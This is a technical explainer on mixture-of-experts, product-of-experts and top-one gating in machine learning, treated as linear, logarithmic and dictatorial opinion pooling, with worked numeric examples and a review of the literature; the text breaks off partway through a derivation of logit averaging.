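# Combining expert models: mixture, product and top-one gating as linear, logarithmic and dictatorial opinion pooling

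## Experts, gates and rules for combining probabilities

Opinion pooling is the problem of combining several people's probabilities for the same events into one set of probabilities. A climate panel faces it when its members disagree and a government wants a single figure. The same problem arises in machine learning when a system must produce one prediction from several models. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), which covers forecasts from both people and computer models, lists "opinion pooling" and "mixture of experts" among the names researchers have used for this problem.

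Machine learning and research on opinion pooling use largely the same formulas. A soft mixture of experts averages the models' probabilities, which statisticians and philosophers call linear pooling. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities, which they call logarithmic or multiplicative pooling. Top-one routing adopts the output of one model chosen for each input, which they call dictatorship.

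### Distributions, experts and gates

A probability distribution over outcomes is a list of nonnegative numbers, one for each outcome, that sum to one. If the outcomes are three possible diagnoses a, b and c, the list (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) assigns probability 0.6 to a and 0.9 to the compound event "a or b".

Neural networks usually produce such a list in two steps. The last layer computes a real number, called a logit, for each outcome. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, so softmax returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because the division cancels it. A logit is therefore an unnormalized log-probability, meaning that it equals the outcome's log-probability plus a constant shared by all the outcomes.

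An expert is a component model that gives a distribution over the outcomes y for an input x. A gate, or router, is a function that uses x to either set a weight for each expert or pick one of them. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced a model whose gate is a separate network, which typically receives the same input as the experts. A softmax produces the gate's weights, so they are positive and sum to one.

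The survey *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines a pooling rule as a function from several probability distributions to one. This function does not take the experts' input as an argument, and its weights are ordinarily fixed numbers. A gate's weights depend on the input, but they are fixed for any single input, so the system applies an ordinary pooling rule to each input, and perhaps a different rule to the next.

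The weights may vary with the input but not with the outcome. Dietrich and List point out that outcome-dependent weights, such as trusting expert 1 about a and expert 2 about c because those are their specialties, can break additivity. If expert 1 assigns (a, b, c) the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and expert 2 assigns (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), then taking a from expert 1, c from expert 2 and b from either gives a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.5, whereas probabilities must sum to 1.

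### The rules, worked on one example

The same two experts each get weight 1/2. They disagree sharply about a and c, but both assign b a probability of 0.3, and neither ranks it first.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average, with nonnegative weights that sum to one:

p(y) = w₁ p₁(y) + w₂ p₂(y) + … + wₙ pₙ(y)

For a this gives half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.35. The whole pool is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35).

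The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, is the weighted geometric average. The weights become exponents, which again sum to one, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes:

p(y) = [p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ] / Z

With two equal weights, the numerator is the square root of the product, which is √0.06 ≈ 0.245 for a and c, and √0.09 = 0.300 for b. Dividing each by the sum of all three, 0.790, gives about (0.31, 0.38, 0.31).

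The multiplicative pool drops the averaging and gives every expert the exponent one:

p(y) = [p₀(y) × p₁(y) × p₂(y) × … × pₙ(y)] / Z

Here p₀ is a fixed distribution, which Dietrich and List call the calibrating function. If it is uniform, it cancels, so the products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, and the pool is about (0.29, 0.43, 0.29). This pool is the equally weighted logarithmic pool raised to the nth power and renormalized, so it ranks the outcomes in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them.

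A dictatorship always returns the same expert's distribution, p(y) = pᵢ(y). It is the extreme case of both the linear and the logarithmic pool, in which expert i has weight one and the others have weight zero. Top-one routing is an input-dependent dictatorship. It returns one expert's distribution unchanged, either (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), depending on the input. If the weights are exactly equal, the gate needs a tie-break. A random dictatorship picks an expert with probability equal to its weight and returns that expert's distribution.

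Only the two product rules favour b. It is the least probable outcome under the linear pool and comes second under either expert alone. The geometric average of two numbers equals their arithmetic average when the numbers are equal and is lower when they differ. The experts agree on b but not on a or c, so geometric averaging lowers only a and c relative to the linear pool, and renormalizing then raises b above its linear-pool value. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likens a mixture to a logical "or" and a product to a logical "and": a mixture keeps outcomes that any expert rates as likely, while a product keeps only those that no expert rates as very unlikely. If one expert gives an outcome zero probability, the product does too, whatever the other experts assign. If every outcome got a zero from at least one expert, the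 product would be zero everywhere and could not be renormalized, which is why Dietrich and List define both product rules only for distributions without zeros. Softmax outputs meet that condition, at least in exact arithmetic.

The calibrating function p₀ can keep b from coming out as the most probable outcome. Suppose the experts started from a shared prior distribution p and each then received separate private evidence. Dietrich and List reason that if no evidence had arrived, all n experts would still report p, and the group should report p as well. The product p₀ × pⁿ must therefore be proportional to p, which makes p₀ proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Now let the shared prior in the example be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Each expert's private evidence has lowered its probability for b from 0.6 to 0.3, and the calibrated pool is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which makes b the least probable outcome. Using the plain product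 amounts to assuming that the shared prior was uniform.

### When the experts agree

Unanimity preservation requires pooling to leave agreement among the experts unchanged. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish two versions in their 2024 survey, *Opinion Pooling*. The global version requires that if all the experts have the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. The local version is stronger. It requires that if the experts all assign the same probability to an event, the pool does too, even if they disagree about other events.

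In the example, both experts give b a probability of 0.3. The linear pool and a dictatorship both return 0.30, but the logarithmic pool returns 0.38 and so violates local unanimity. It still satisfies global unanimity, because when the experts report identical distributions, their geometric average is that same distribution. The multiplicative pool with a uniform p₀ violates both conditions, since it turns two identical reports of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

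Whether that last result is a defect depends on where the experts got their opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which one doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. Christensen thinks the first doctor should become more confident, but any average would lower the figure. A plain product gives 99.9%. If the two doctors had reasoned from the same chart and textbook, however, the second opinion would add much less, and such a large increase would be hard to justify.

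### Which gating rule is which pooling rule

| Gating rule | Pooling rule | What the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Soft gating of the experts' probabilities | Linear pool | The gate's outputs for the input; they sum to one |
| Weighted average of the experts' logits, then softmax | Logarithmic pool | Exponents that sum to one |
| Product of experts | Multiplicative pool | Exponent one for every expert, so they sum to n |
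| Top-one routing | Input-dependent dictatorship | One for the chosen expert, zero for the others |

Papers use the names in the two middle rows inconsistently. Zhou (2016), in *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes*, identifies the linear pool with the mixture of experts and treats the product of experts as the logarithmic pool in which every exponent is one. *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) uses "product of experts" in the same way. Razafindralambo and colleagues use it for the normalized geometric mean, with exponents of 1/2 for two models. Elkin and Pettigrew call the whole family "multiplicative", allow the exponents to sum to any positive number, and count geometric pooling as one branch of it. The sum of the exponents matters more than the label, because a sum of one preserves global unanimity, while a sum of n turns two moderately confident experts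 into a very confident system.

### Coherent beliefs and coherent preferences

A system's beliefs are coherent if a single probability distribution represents them and the system revises that distribution by Bayes' rule. When evidence rules out some outcomes, Bayes' rule sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others in proportion. When Expert 1 learns that c is false, its probabilities change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.67, 0.33, 0). The arguments that Elkin and Pettigrew cite for the rule include one about betting: an agent who plans to revise in any other way is vulnerable to a series of bets over time that together lose money whatever happens.

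All the rules above output a probability distribution, so they meet the first half of the requirement. The second half is harder to meet because a combined system can take in evidence either before or after pooling. A rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result in both cases. Similarly, a rule has the marginalization property if it gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, for instance by treating a and b as one.

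The system needs preferences when it has to act. Given a distribution and a value for each possible result, it can compare options by their expected value. Coherent preferences contain no cycles. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up holding what it started with. Coherence also requires that the system never chooses an option over one that every expert ranks higher. This condition is separate from unanimity preservation, which concerns agreement about probabilities rather than actions, and a rule can satisfy either without the other.

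### Two histories

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that has to make a decision together. Its members agree on how good each result would be but disagree about how likely the relevant circumstances are. Later authors mostly started from requirements, called axioms, and asked which formulas satisfy them. Madansky proposed external Bayesianity in 1964, and around 1980 Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, found axioms that only linear pools satisfy. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) became the classic review of these results. Dietrich and List credit multiplicative pooling to a 2010 paper by Dietrich, eight years after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton published his product of experts.

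A single network learns slowly when it has to learn several different subtasks, because changes that help with one subtask disturb the others. Jacobs and colleagues developed the mixture of experts to address this problem. It divides the work among several experts, and the gate learns which cases to send to each. They tested it on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and the other 25 for testing. Systems of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data to reach the target error, while ordinary networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. Both reached 90% accuracy on the new speakers. In every run, the gate ended up giving almost all the weight to two or three experts. In the same year, *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) extended the idea to a system that splits its inputs into regions and then splits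 those regions again.

In decision analysis, Zhou observes, the experts' probabilities are usually given and the analyst chooses the weights. In machine learning, training typically sets both the probabilities and the weights. An axiom about how to pool given opinions therefore still applies to a trained system, but it doesn't specify how training should shape those opinions.

Robert Jacobs, the first author of the 1991 model, connected the two literatures in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995). The paper reviews two families of methods for a decision maker who consults several experts: the linear opinion pool and the supra-Bayesian approach, in which the decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and updates his or her own prior on them. Jacobs argued that the main obstacle in both is that experts' opinions tend to be highly correlated. He showed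 that m dependent experts are worth the same as k independent ones, where k ≤ m, and in some cases he could calculate k exactly. He wanted either training procedures that make experts more independent or pooling methods that model the dependence. The plain product does neither, so if expert 2 is a copy of expert 1, it assigns 0.78 to outcome a when the right answer is still 0.6.

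## Soft gating as a weighted average of probabilities

In the 1991 model of Jacobs and colleagues, each expert i turns the input x into a distribution Pᵢ(y | x), where the bar means "given". The gate's softmax gives each expert a weight gᵢ(x), and the system's prediction is the average of the experts' distributions under these weights:

P(y | x) = g₁(x) P₁(y | x) + … + gₙ(x) Pₙ(y | x)

For any single input, soft gating is a linear pool. In the running example, the experts' distributions over a, b and c are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and equal weights give (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). If the gate's logit for expert 1 is 2.2 higher than its logit for expert 2, the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction becomes (0.55, 0.30, 0.15).

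### Averaging outputs or averaging distributions

Earlier modular networks also used a gate to compute a weighted average, but they averaged the experts' outputs and trained the system on the error of the result. Suppose that each expert predicts a temperature by giving a single number. Expert 1 gives 9, expert 2 gives 13, and the weights are equal, so the blended output is 11. If the correct answer d is 10, the blended error is (10 − 11)² = 1. With oᵢ for the output of expert i, the general formula is:

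blended error = (d − Σ gᵢ oᵢ)²

Training reduces this error by lowering both outputs, because the blend is too high. This moves expert 1, which is already below the target at 9, further away from it. If expert 2 stayed at 13, expert 1 would have to output 7 for the error to reach zero. In his lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton draws a similar case and asks whether anyone really wants to move a predictor away from the target. Jacobs and colleagues object that under the blended error each expert has to cancel the error left by the others, so a change in one expert changes the task of all the rest. This tends to produce a system that uses many experts for every case.

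They replaced the blended error with one based on probabilities. It treats each output as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with variance one), averages the curves using the gate's weights, and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the correct answer. Leaving out a constant, this gives:

mixture error = −log Σ gᵢ exp(−½ (d − oᵢ)²)

The sum inside the logarithm is a linear pool of the experts' bell curves. Minimizing the blended error, which is a squared error, instead amounts to fitting one bell curve centred on the blended output. In the temperature example, that curve peaks at 11, whereas the linear pool has peaks at 9 and 13 and a dip at 11. Hinton's slides use the exchange rate of the Canadian dollar on the day after a Quebec referendum, which could be 70 or 75 cents depending on the vote. A pool can put a peak at each value, whereas a blend would predict 72.5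 cents, which is wrong for either result.

The two kinds of averaging are the same when each expert outputs a list of probabilities, because averaging the lists is linear pooling. To score their vowel classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues averaged the experts' distributions over the vowels using the gate's weights and took the most probable vowel as the answer. Mixture layers inside transformers, by contrast, average internal vectors that are not probabilities.

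### The hidden choice of an expert

A two-step lottery produces the same probabilities as a linear pool. The lottery first draws an expert, with the gate's weights as the chances, and then draws an outcome from that expert's distribution. In the running example, outcome a has probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.35, the same as in the pool. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, base their statistical model on this lottery. They assume that a hidden choice selects one of several processes in the environment to generate y, and that each expert models one of these processes.

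The lottery is a random dictatorship, so a sample from a linear pool has the same distribution as the outcome of a random dictatorship with the same weights. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the name "random dictatorship" for linear pooling over outcomes and points out the drawback that no expert can veto an outcome. If expert 1 gave c a probability of zero, c would still come up 30% of the time, because expert 2 is chosen for half the draws and gives c a probability of 0.6.

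The equivalence holds for the outcome but not for the reported distribution. The random dictatorship reports either (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), while the pool always reports (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). This matters when the score depends on the reported probabilities. If a occurs, the negative log probability is 1.05 for the pool and either 0.51 or 2.30 for the random dictatorship, which averages 1.41. The pool's value cannot exceed that average, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

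Jacobs and colleagues also tried the weighted average of the experts' separate squared errors, Σ gᵢ (d − oᵢ)², as an error function. It corresponds to the random dictatorship because, if each expert predicts a bell curve of variance one, it is twice the expected log penalty of a randomly drawn expert, up to an additive constant. They report that it works in practice but that the mixture error performs better.

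Another difference appears when there are several inputs, because the lottery can draw one expert for all of them or draw again each time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies how to combine people's preferences in a single AI model, treats these two procedures as equivalent because they have the same average impact, but they give different joint probabilities. Suppose two inputs both produce the distributions in the running example. If the lottery draws a new expert each time, the chance of getting *a* twice is 0.35², or about 0.12. If one expert decides both, the chance is ½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.1², or about 0.19. A soft gate that makes a separate prediction for each input matches the lottery with a new draw each time.

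### Responsibilities and specialization

Once the outcome has occurred, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the hidden choice fell on expert i. The gate's weight is the prior probability, and the probability that the expert gave to the outcome is the likelihood:

hᵢ = gᵢ(x) Pᵢ(y | x) / Σⱼ gⱼ(x) Pⱼ(y | x)

This number is the expert's responsibility for the case. After outcome c in the running example, the products in the numerator are ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 for expert 1 and ½ × 0.6 = 0.30 for expert 2. Dividing by their sum, 0.35, gives responsibilities of 1/7 and 6/7. After outcome a, the responsibilities are 6/7 and 1/7. After outcome b, they stay at 1/2 each because both experts gave b the same probability.

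Jordan and Jacobs point out that the distinction between prior and posterior weights is meaningful only during training, when the correct outcome is available. This gate computes its weights from the input alone, while other gates use Bayes' rule to update their weights as evidence arrives.

Jacobs and Jordan show in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that training moves the gate's weights towards the responsibilities. The change in expert i's logit is proportional to hᵢ − gᵢ, so outcome c raises expert 2's logit in proportion to 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 and lowers expert 1's by the same amount. Each expert also learns from the case in proportion to its responsibility, so expert 2 receives 6/7 of the correction it would receive alone, and expert 1 receives 1/7 of its own.

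Experts specialize because these two effects reinforce each other. The expert that predicted better gets a larger share of the correction and a larger weight on similar inputs, and that weight increases its share of the next correction. An expert with almost no responsibility for a case barely changes, so it keeps what it has learned about other cases.

The temperature example shows why the mixture error does this better than the average of squared errors. The correct answer is 10, and the experts' outputs of 9 and 13 miss it by 1 and 3. Under the mixture error, the pull on each output is the expert's responsibility times its distance from the target. The responsibilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pull on expert 1 is about 18 times as strong as the pull on expert 2. Under the average of squared errors, the pull is proportional to the gate's weight times the distance, so the pull on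 expert 2 is three times as strong as the pull on expert 1. Jacobs and colleagues note that this difference matters most early in training, when the gate's weights are still equal and every expert is far from the target.

They also traced how specialization begins in their vowel experiment. All the experts first moved towards the same compromise boundary, the best one for a single expert handling every case. They diverged once some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other.

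Jacobs and Jordan tested whether training also matches experts to suitable tasks. Their system was given an image of one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina and had to report either what the object was or where it was. Two of the three experts had a hidden layer, but the "where" task could be learned without one. In every simulation, the expert with no hidden layer learned the "where" task, and one of the other two learned to identify the objects.

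The gate's input also affects how the experts divide the cases. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, trained mixtures to recognize ten vowels spoken by 75 people. When the gate and the experts both received only two resonant frequencies of each vowel, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, it assigned groups of speakers to different experts. In a typical run, it assigned 27 of the 32 men to one expert and 13 of the 15 children to another, although the system had no labels identifying speakers as men or children.

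Nowlan and Hinton also observed that by the end of training the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to one. The trained system was still a linear pool, but on most inputs its output was close to that of a single expert.

### Weights that depend on the input or on the outcome

The weights in a linear pool may be fixed or may vary with the input or the outcome. Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021), in *Local prediction pools*, call a pool with fixed weights "global" and propose "local" pools whose weights depend on the circumstances of the forecast. Their method measures how well each expert predicted in similar past circumstances and passes the results through a softmax to get the weights. If there are no similar cases, all experts get equal weight. Statisticians designed this soft gate to combine ready-made forecasts from models or people.

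Weights of this kind are the same for every outcome at a given input, so the pooled probabilities always sum to one.

Weights that depend on the outcome are tempting when experts know about different subjects. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, imagines Laura and Ray, who are asked whether an interest rate will have only a limited effect on two sectors. Laura gives a probability of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for real estate, and Ray gives the reverse. Each treats the sectors as independent and so gives 0.09 for a limited effect on both. Every linear pool keeps the 0.09, but Hill calls the agreement spurious because it comes from two large disagreements that happen to cancel. If Laura were the better judge of labour and Ray of real estate, it would make more sense to use 0.9 for each sector, which would give 0.81 for both under the same independence assumption.

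Choosing a different weight for each event would follow each expert on his or her own subject, but it runs into the additivity problem that Dietrich and List describe. A compound event can expose the problem too. Suppose that in the running example expert 1 gets weight 0.8 for a and weight 0.5 for both b and the compound event "a or b", with the rest going to expert 2:

| Event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Weight of expert 1 | Result |
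|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| a or b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Since a and b cannot both occur, the probability of "a or b" should be 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, not 0.65. Someone who bet at these odds would lose money for certain. They could pay 0.80 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if a occurs and one that pays 1 if b occurs, and sell a ticket that pays 1 if either occurs for only 0.65. The payouts always cancel, leaving a loss of 0.15.

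Economists have nevertheless had some success with outcome-dependent weights in forecasting. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, give a foundation for such weights that guarantees the combined forecast is a proper distribution. A decision maker first considers what to believe if each expert named a single value instead of giving a distribution. For every combination of named values, the decision maker sets a weight for each expert and assigns any remaining weight to a baseline distribution, which the decision maker also supplies. The combined forecast is the average of the resulting beliefs over all combinations, weighted by how probable each combination is under the experts' actual distributions.

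In the running example, the procedure draws one outcome from each expert independently. It keeps expert 1's draw with probability 0.5 if it is a, 0.25 if it is b and 0 if it is c. It keeps expert 2's draw with probability 0 if it is a, 0.25 if it is b and 0.5 if it is c. These probabilities never add up to more than one, and in the remaining cases the outcome comes from the uniform baseline. Expert 1 then contributes 0.30 to a and 0.075 to b, expert 2 contributes 0.075 to b and 0.30 to c, and the baseline contributes the remaining 0.25, or about 0.083 to each outcome. The total is about (0.38, 0.23, 0.38). The exact values must sum to one because every run ends with exactly one outcome.

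*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (Matano and Irie, 2026) uses a formula that reflects this. The experts' weights vary with the outcome, but the baseline's weight is constant. Johnson and West's general formula for several experts also varies the baseline's weight, which looks like a slip. In this example, it would make the probabilities sum to 1.25.

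This method does not preserve unanimity. If both experts reported (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it would return about (0.47, 0.32, 0.22), because it would discard many of the draws and use the baseline instead. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with more than two outcomes, any rule that preserves unanimity and bases its probability for each event only on the experts' probabilities for that event must be a linear pool with the same weights for every event. Any other rule must therefore lack at least one of these two properties.

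The gain in accuracy from outcome-dependent weights can also be small. Matano and Irie show that the bell-shaped weights Johnson and West used can flatten into constants when estimated from data, which produces an ordinary linear pool. They propose softmax weights instead. In one simulation, one expert was right about the centre of the distribution and the other about its tails. With 1,000 observations, their more flexible softmax version reached an average log score of −2.469, against −2.499 for a linear pool with optimized fixed weights (higher is better). With ten observations, the linear pool did better, at −2.500 against −2.531. Each figure comes from a single simulated data set.

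### Is a learned gate still a pooling rule?

*An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* observes that philosophers mostly treat the weights as set outside the model, as a measure of something like trust in each expert. A gate learns its weights from data and changes them with every input, so it may not seem like a pooling rule.

The objection fails for a single input, because the trained gate's weights are then fixed. The gate doesn't use the experts' distributions to compute the weights, so they would be the same if those distributions were different. It also doesn't matter that the weights were learned from data, since Dietrich and List suggest that weights could reflect each expert's competence.

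The answer would be different if the gate used the experts' distributions. For example, if a gate gave more weight to whichever expert was more confident, an expert that moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would raise its own weight. The combination would still be a valid distribution, but not a linear pool in the classical sense.

A gate can also learn to combine experts that have already been trained, which is close to the classical problem of pooling given opinions. In *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, Xu, Jordan and Hinton left two existing classifiers unchanged and trained only the gate. The classifiers had test accuracies of 89.2% and 92.7%, and the gated combination reached 99.0%.

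The objection is stronger when we compare different inputs. Two inputs can produce the same pair of expert distributions but different gate weights. The system then combines the same opinions into different predictions, which no single pooling rule can do.

The system can also depart from an overall frequency on which the experts agree. Suppose half of all inputs are photographs taken by day and half by night. Expert 1 puts the probability of outcome a at 0.8 by day and 0.2 by night, and expert 2 does the reverse. Both experts imply that a occurs in 50% of all cases, as would any average of the two with fixed weights. But if the gate gives a weight of 0.9 to expert 1 by day and to expert 2 by night, the system's probability for a is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in both conditions, and therefore overall. If the gate favors the right expert in each condition, 0.74 is the better figure, and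 the experts' agreement on 50% was spurious, like Laura and Ray's agreement on 0.09.

Xu and colleagues' model offers a way to recover fixed weights. It gives each expert a fixed weight αᵢ and also a distribution over inputs, P(x | i), which describes the cases that belong to that expert. The system as a whole is then a linear pool of joint distributions over inputs and outcomes:

P(x, y) = Σ αᵢ P(x | i) Pᵢ(y | x)

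Conditioning on the input by Bayes' rule turns the fixed weights into a gate, with gᵢ(x) proportional to αᵢ P(x | i). In the photograph example, if both fixed weights are 1/2, 90% of expert 1's cases are daytime photographs and 90% of expert 2's are night-time ones, the result is the gate described above. Each expert's overall probability for a, counted over its own cases, is now 0.74, and so is the pool's.

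Any soft gate can be rewritten in this way given a probability distribution P(x) over the inputs. The weight αᵢ is the gate's average weight for expert i, and P(x | i) is proportional to gᵢ(x) P(x). But these distributions P(x | i) come from the gate, not from the experts, so whether the whole system counts as one linear pool depends on whether an expert's opinion includes which cases it is meant to handle.

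## Products of experts and averaged logits as logarithmic pooling

A linear pool is never sharper than its sharpest expert. In the running example, neither expert gives any outcome a probability above 0.6, so no weighted average of the two can either. This limit matters most when an outcome has many parts, as an image does. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, estimates that a face's shape, pose, expression and lighting take about 35 numbers to specify. To cover all faces together, the experts in a mixture must each be vague about these numbers, so their average is vague too. Hinton proposes multiplying the experts' probabilities and renormalizing, which can give a much sharper distribution than any single expert's.

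### One constraint per expert

An expert in a product does not have to model the whole outcome. Hinton gives the example of a model of English sentences in which one expert gives high probability to sentences whose tenses agree, another to sentences whose subjects and verbs agree in number, and another to sentences that put size adjectives before colour adjectives, as in "big red bus". Each expert alone would give high probability to many nonsensical sentences. The product gives high probability only to sentences that satisfy all the constraints, so an expert can give high probability to bad sentences as long as other experts give them low probability.

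Hinton tried this on points in a plane that formed tight clusters on a grid. He used 15 experts, each a mixture of a uniform distribution and one bell curve. After training, each cluster lay where two long, thin bell curves crossed, and five of the experts were unnecessary. The trained model also generated points at one grid position that had no data. A mixture of bell curves would have needed a separate curve for each cluster and left that position empty.

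Like the linear pool, this rule can be described as a lottery, but here every expert draws an outcome independently, and the result counts only if all the draws match. In the running example, the probability that both experts draw a is 0.06, that both draw b is 0.09, and that both draw c is 0.06. They agree 21% of the time, and b accounts for 0.09/0.21, or 43%, of the agreements, which is its probability in the multiplicative pool. Hinton recommends this procedure for understanding products, but it is very slow in practice because experts with many possible outcomes almost never agree by chance.

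### How strong the veto is

Hinton, in *Products of Experts*, a shorter earlier paper, explains that a low probability from one expert rules out an outcome that satisfies the other experts' constraints. The strength of this veto depends on the exponents. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives the example of one expert that assigns an event a probability of 0.001 and another that assigns it 0.5. With equal weights, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) puts the logarithmic pool at about 0.03. The table adds the other two pools and a case in which nine experts say 0.5:

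| Pool | One expert at 0.001, one at 0.5 | One expert at 0.001, nine at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Multiplicative | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the multiplicative pool, an expert that assigns probability 0.5 multiplies the probabilities of both outcomes by the same number, so it has no effect. In the logarithmic pool, the same expert takes up part of the total exponent, which weakens the confident expert. With ten equally weighted experts, the near-zero probability is raised to the power 1/10, which makes it a much weaker veto.

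### Exponents that sum to one and exponents of one each

Bell curves show the difference between the two product rules most clearly. Suppose that n experts all report the same bell curve, with centre μ and variance σ². Its height at y is proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²). If each expert has the exponent 1/n, the exponents add up to one and the product is the original curve. If each has the exponent one, the product is proportional to

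exp(−n(y − μ)²/2σ²)

The multiplicative pool of n identical bell curves with variance σ² is a bell curve with the same centre and variance σ²/n. If a hundred thermometers each report a standard deviation of one degree, the logarithmic pool also has a standard deviation of one degree, while the multiplicative pool has a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree. The smaller figure is right if the thermometers' errors are independent, but far too small if the thermometers all make the same error.

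Moving the experts' centres apart does not change the variance under either product rule. In the earlier temperature example, the experts' bell curves have variance 1 and centres at 9 and 13. Both product rules give a single peak at 11, with variance 1 for the logarithmic pool and ½ for the multiplicative pool. The linear pool has two separate peaks, and the experts' disagreement raises its variance to 5. The logarithmic pool here is also the curve that the blended error fits, so Jacobs and colleagues in effect replaced a logarithmic pool with a linear one when they replaced the blended error with the mixture error.

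In a multiplicative pool, an expert that outputs a smaller variance has more influence on the result, even without a gate. Suppose expert 2, with its centre at 13, has variance 4 instead of 1. The inverse variances add, which gives the pool a centre of 9.8 and a variance of 0.8.

Hinton considered giving each expert an adjustable exponent but found it easier to fix every exponent at one and set each expert's sharpness through training. An expert with an exponent of 100 is equivalent to 100 copies of that expert whose hidden variables must all take the same values, which makes those values harder to infer. Fixed exponents work because the experts are trained together, so if their product is too sharp, training makes the experts less sharp.

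Experts trained separately have each learned to fit the data alone, so their plain product would usually be too sharp. Hinton suggests beginning by raising their distributions to fractional powers. His later simulations, however, favoured starting with random, very vague experts, because separately trained ones more often got stuck in poor solutions. The right exponents also depend on what information the experts share, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works through case by case.

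The loose naming noted in the first section often hides this distinction. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* defines the logarithmic pool with weights that sum to one, but it describes any sum of logits as exactly logarithmic pooling and includes Hinton's product, whose exponents sum to n, among its examples.

Hinton also derives a guarantee for exponents that sum to one. Whatever the outcome, the negative log probability under the logarithmic pool is lower than the weighted average of the experts' negative log probabilities by log(1/Z), where Z is the pool's normalizing constant. In the running example Z is 0.790, so the gain is 0.236. If a occurs, the experts' average is 1.41 and the pool's value is 1.17. If b occurs, the average is 1.20 and the pool's value is 0.97. Identical experts have Z = 1 and gain nothing, so the gain comes entirely from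 disagreement. The best expert may still do better than the pool. For example, expert 1 alone scores 0.51 when a occurs.

### Why the normalizing constant makes training hard

Normalizing a product over three outcomes means adding three numbers. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, the sum has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, terms, which is too many to add up directly. A linear pool doesn't need this sum because an average of distributions already sums to one.

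Training needs to know how the constant changes when an expert changes. Let fₘ be the distribution of expert m, θₘ its parameters and d an observed image. The slope of the product's log probability for d is:

∂ log p(d)/∂θₘ = ∂ log fₘ(d)/∂θₘ − Σ p(c) ∂ log fₘ(c)/∂θₘ

The sum runs over every possible image c. Following this slope raises the expert's probability for the observed image and lowers it for images to which the whole product currently assigns high probability. Estimating the sum requires sample images from the product. Generating them takes a long simulation, and they vary so much that the noise hides the slope.

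Hinton's solution, contrastive divergence, runs only one step of that simulation. It starts from a real image, infers values for each expert's hidden variables, and then draws a reconstructed image from the product of the experts' distributions given those values. Training makes the real image more probable and the reconstruction less probable. This update leaves out part of the true slope, so Hinton checked it on networks small enough for exact calculation. A single update made the training data less probable in only 2 of 1,000 random networks.

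He also trained a separate product on each of the ten handwritten digits and fed their scores into a simple classifier. The classifier mislabeled 1.1% of test images, compared with 5.1% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training image. Hinton acknowledges that he chose the network design using the same test images, so the 1.1% is somewhat optimistic.

Classifiers and language models avoid most of this difficulty. Their outputs come from a fixed list of classes or words, so the softmax can compute the normalizing constant directly.

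### Averaging logits

For networks that end in a softmax, logarithmic pooling requires only an average of logits. Let zᵢ(y) be expert i's logit for outcome y, and let Zᵢ be the sum of the exponentials of its logits, so that pᵢ(y) = exp(zᵢ(y))/Zᵢ. Exponentiating the weighted average of the logits gives:

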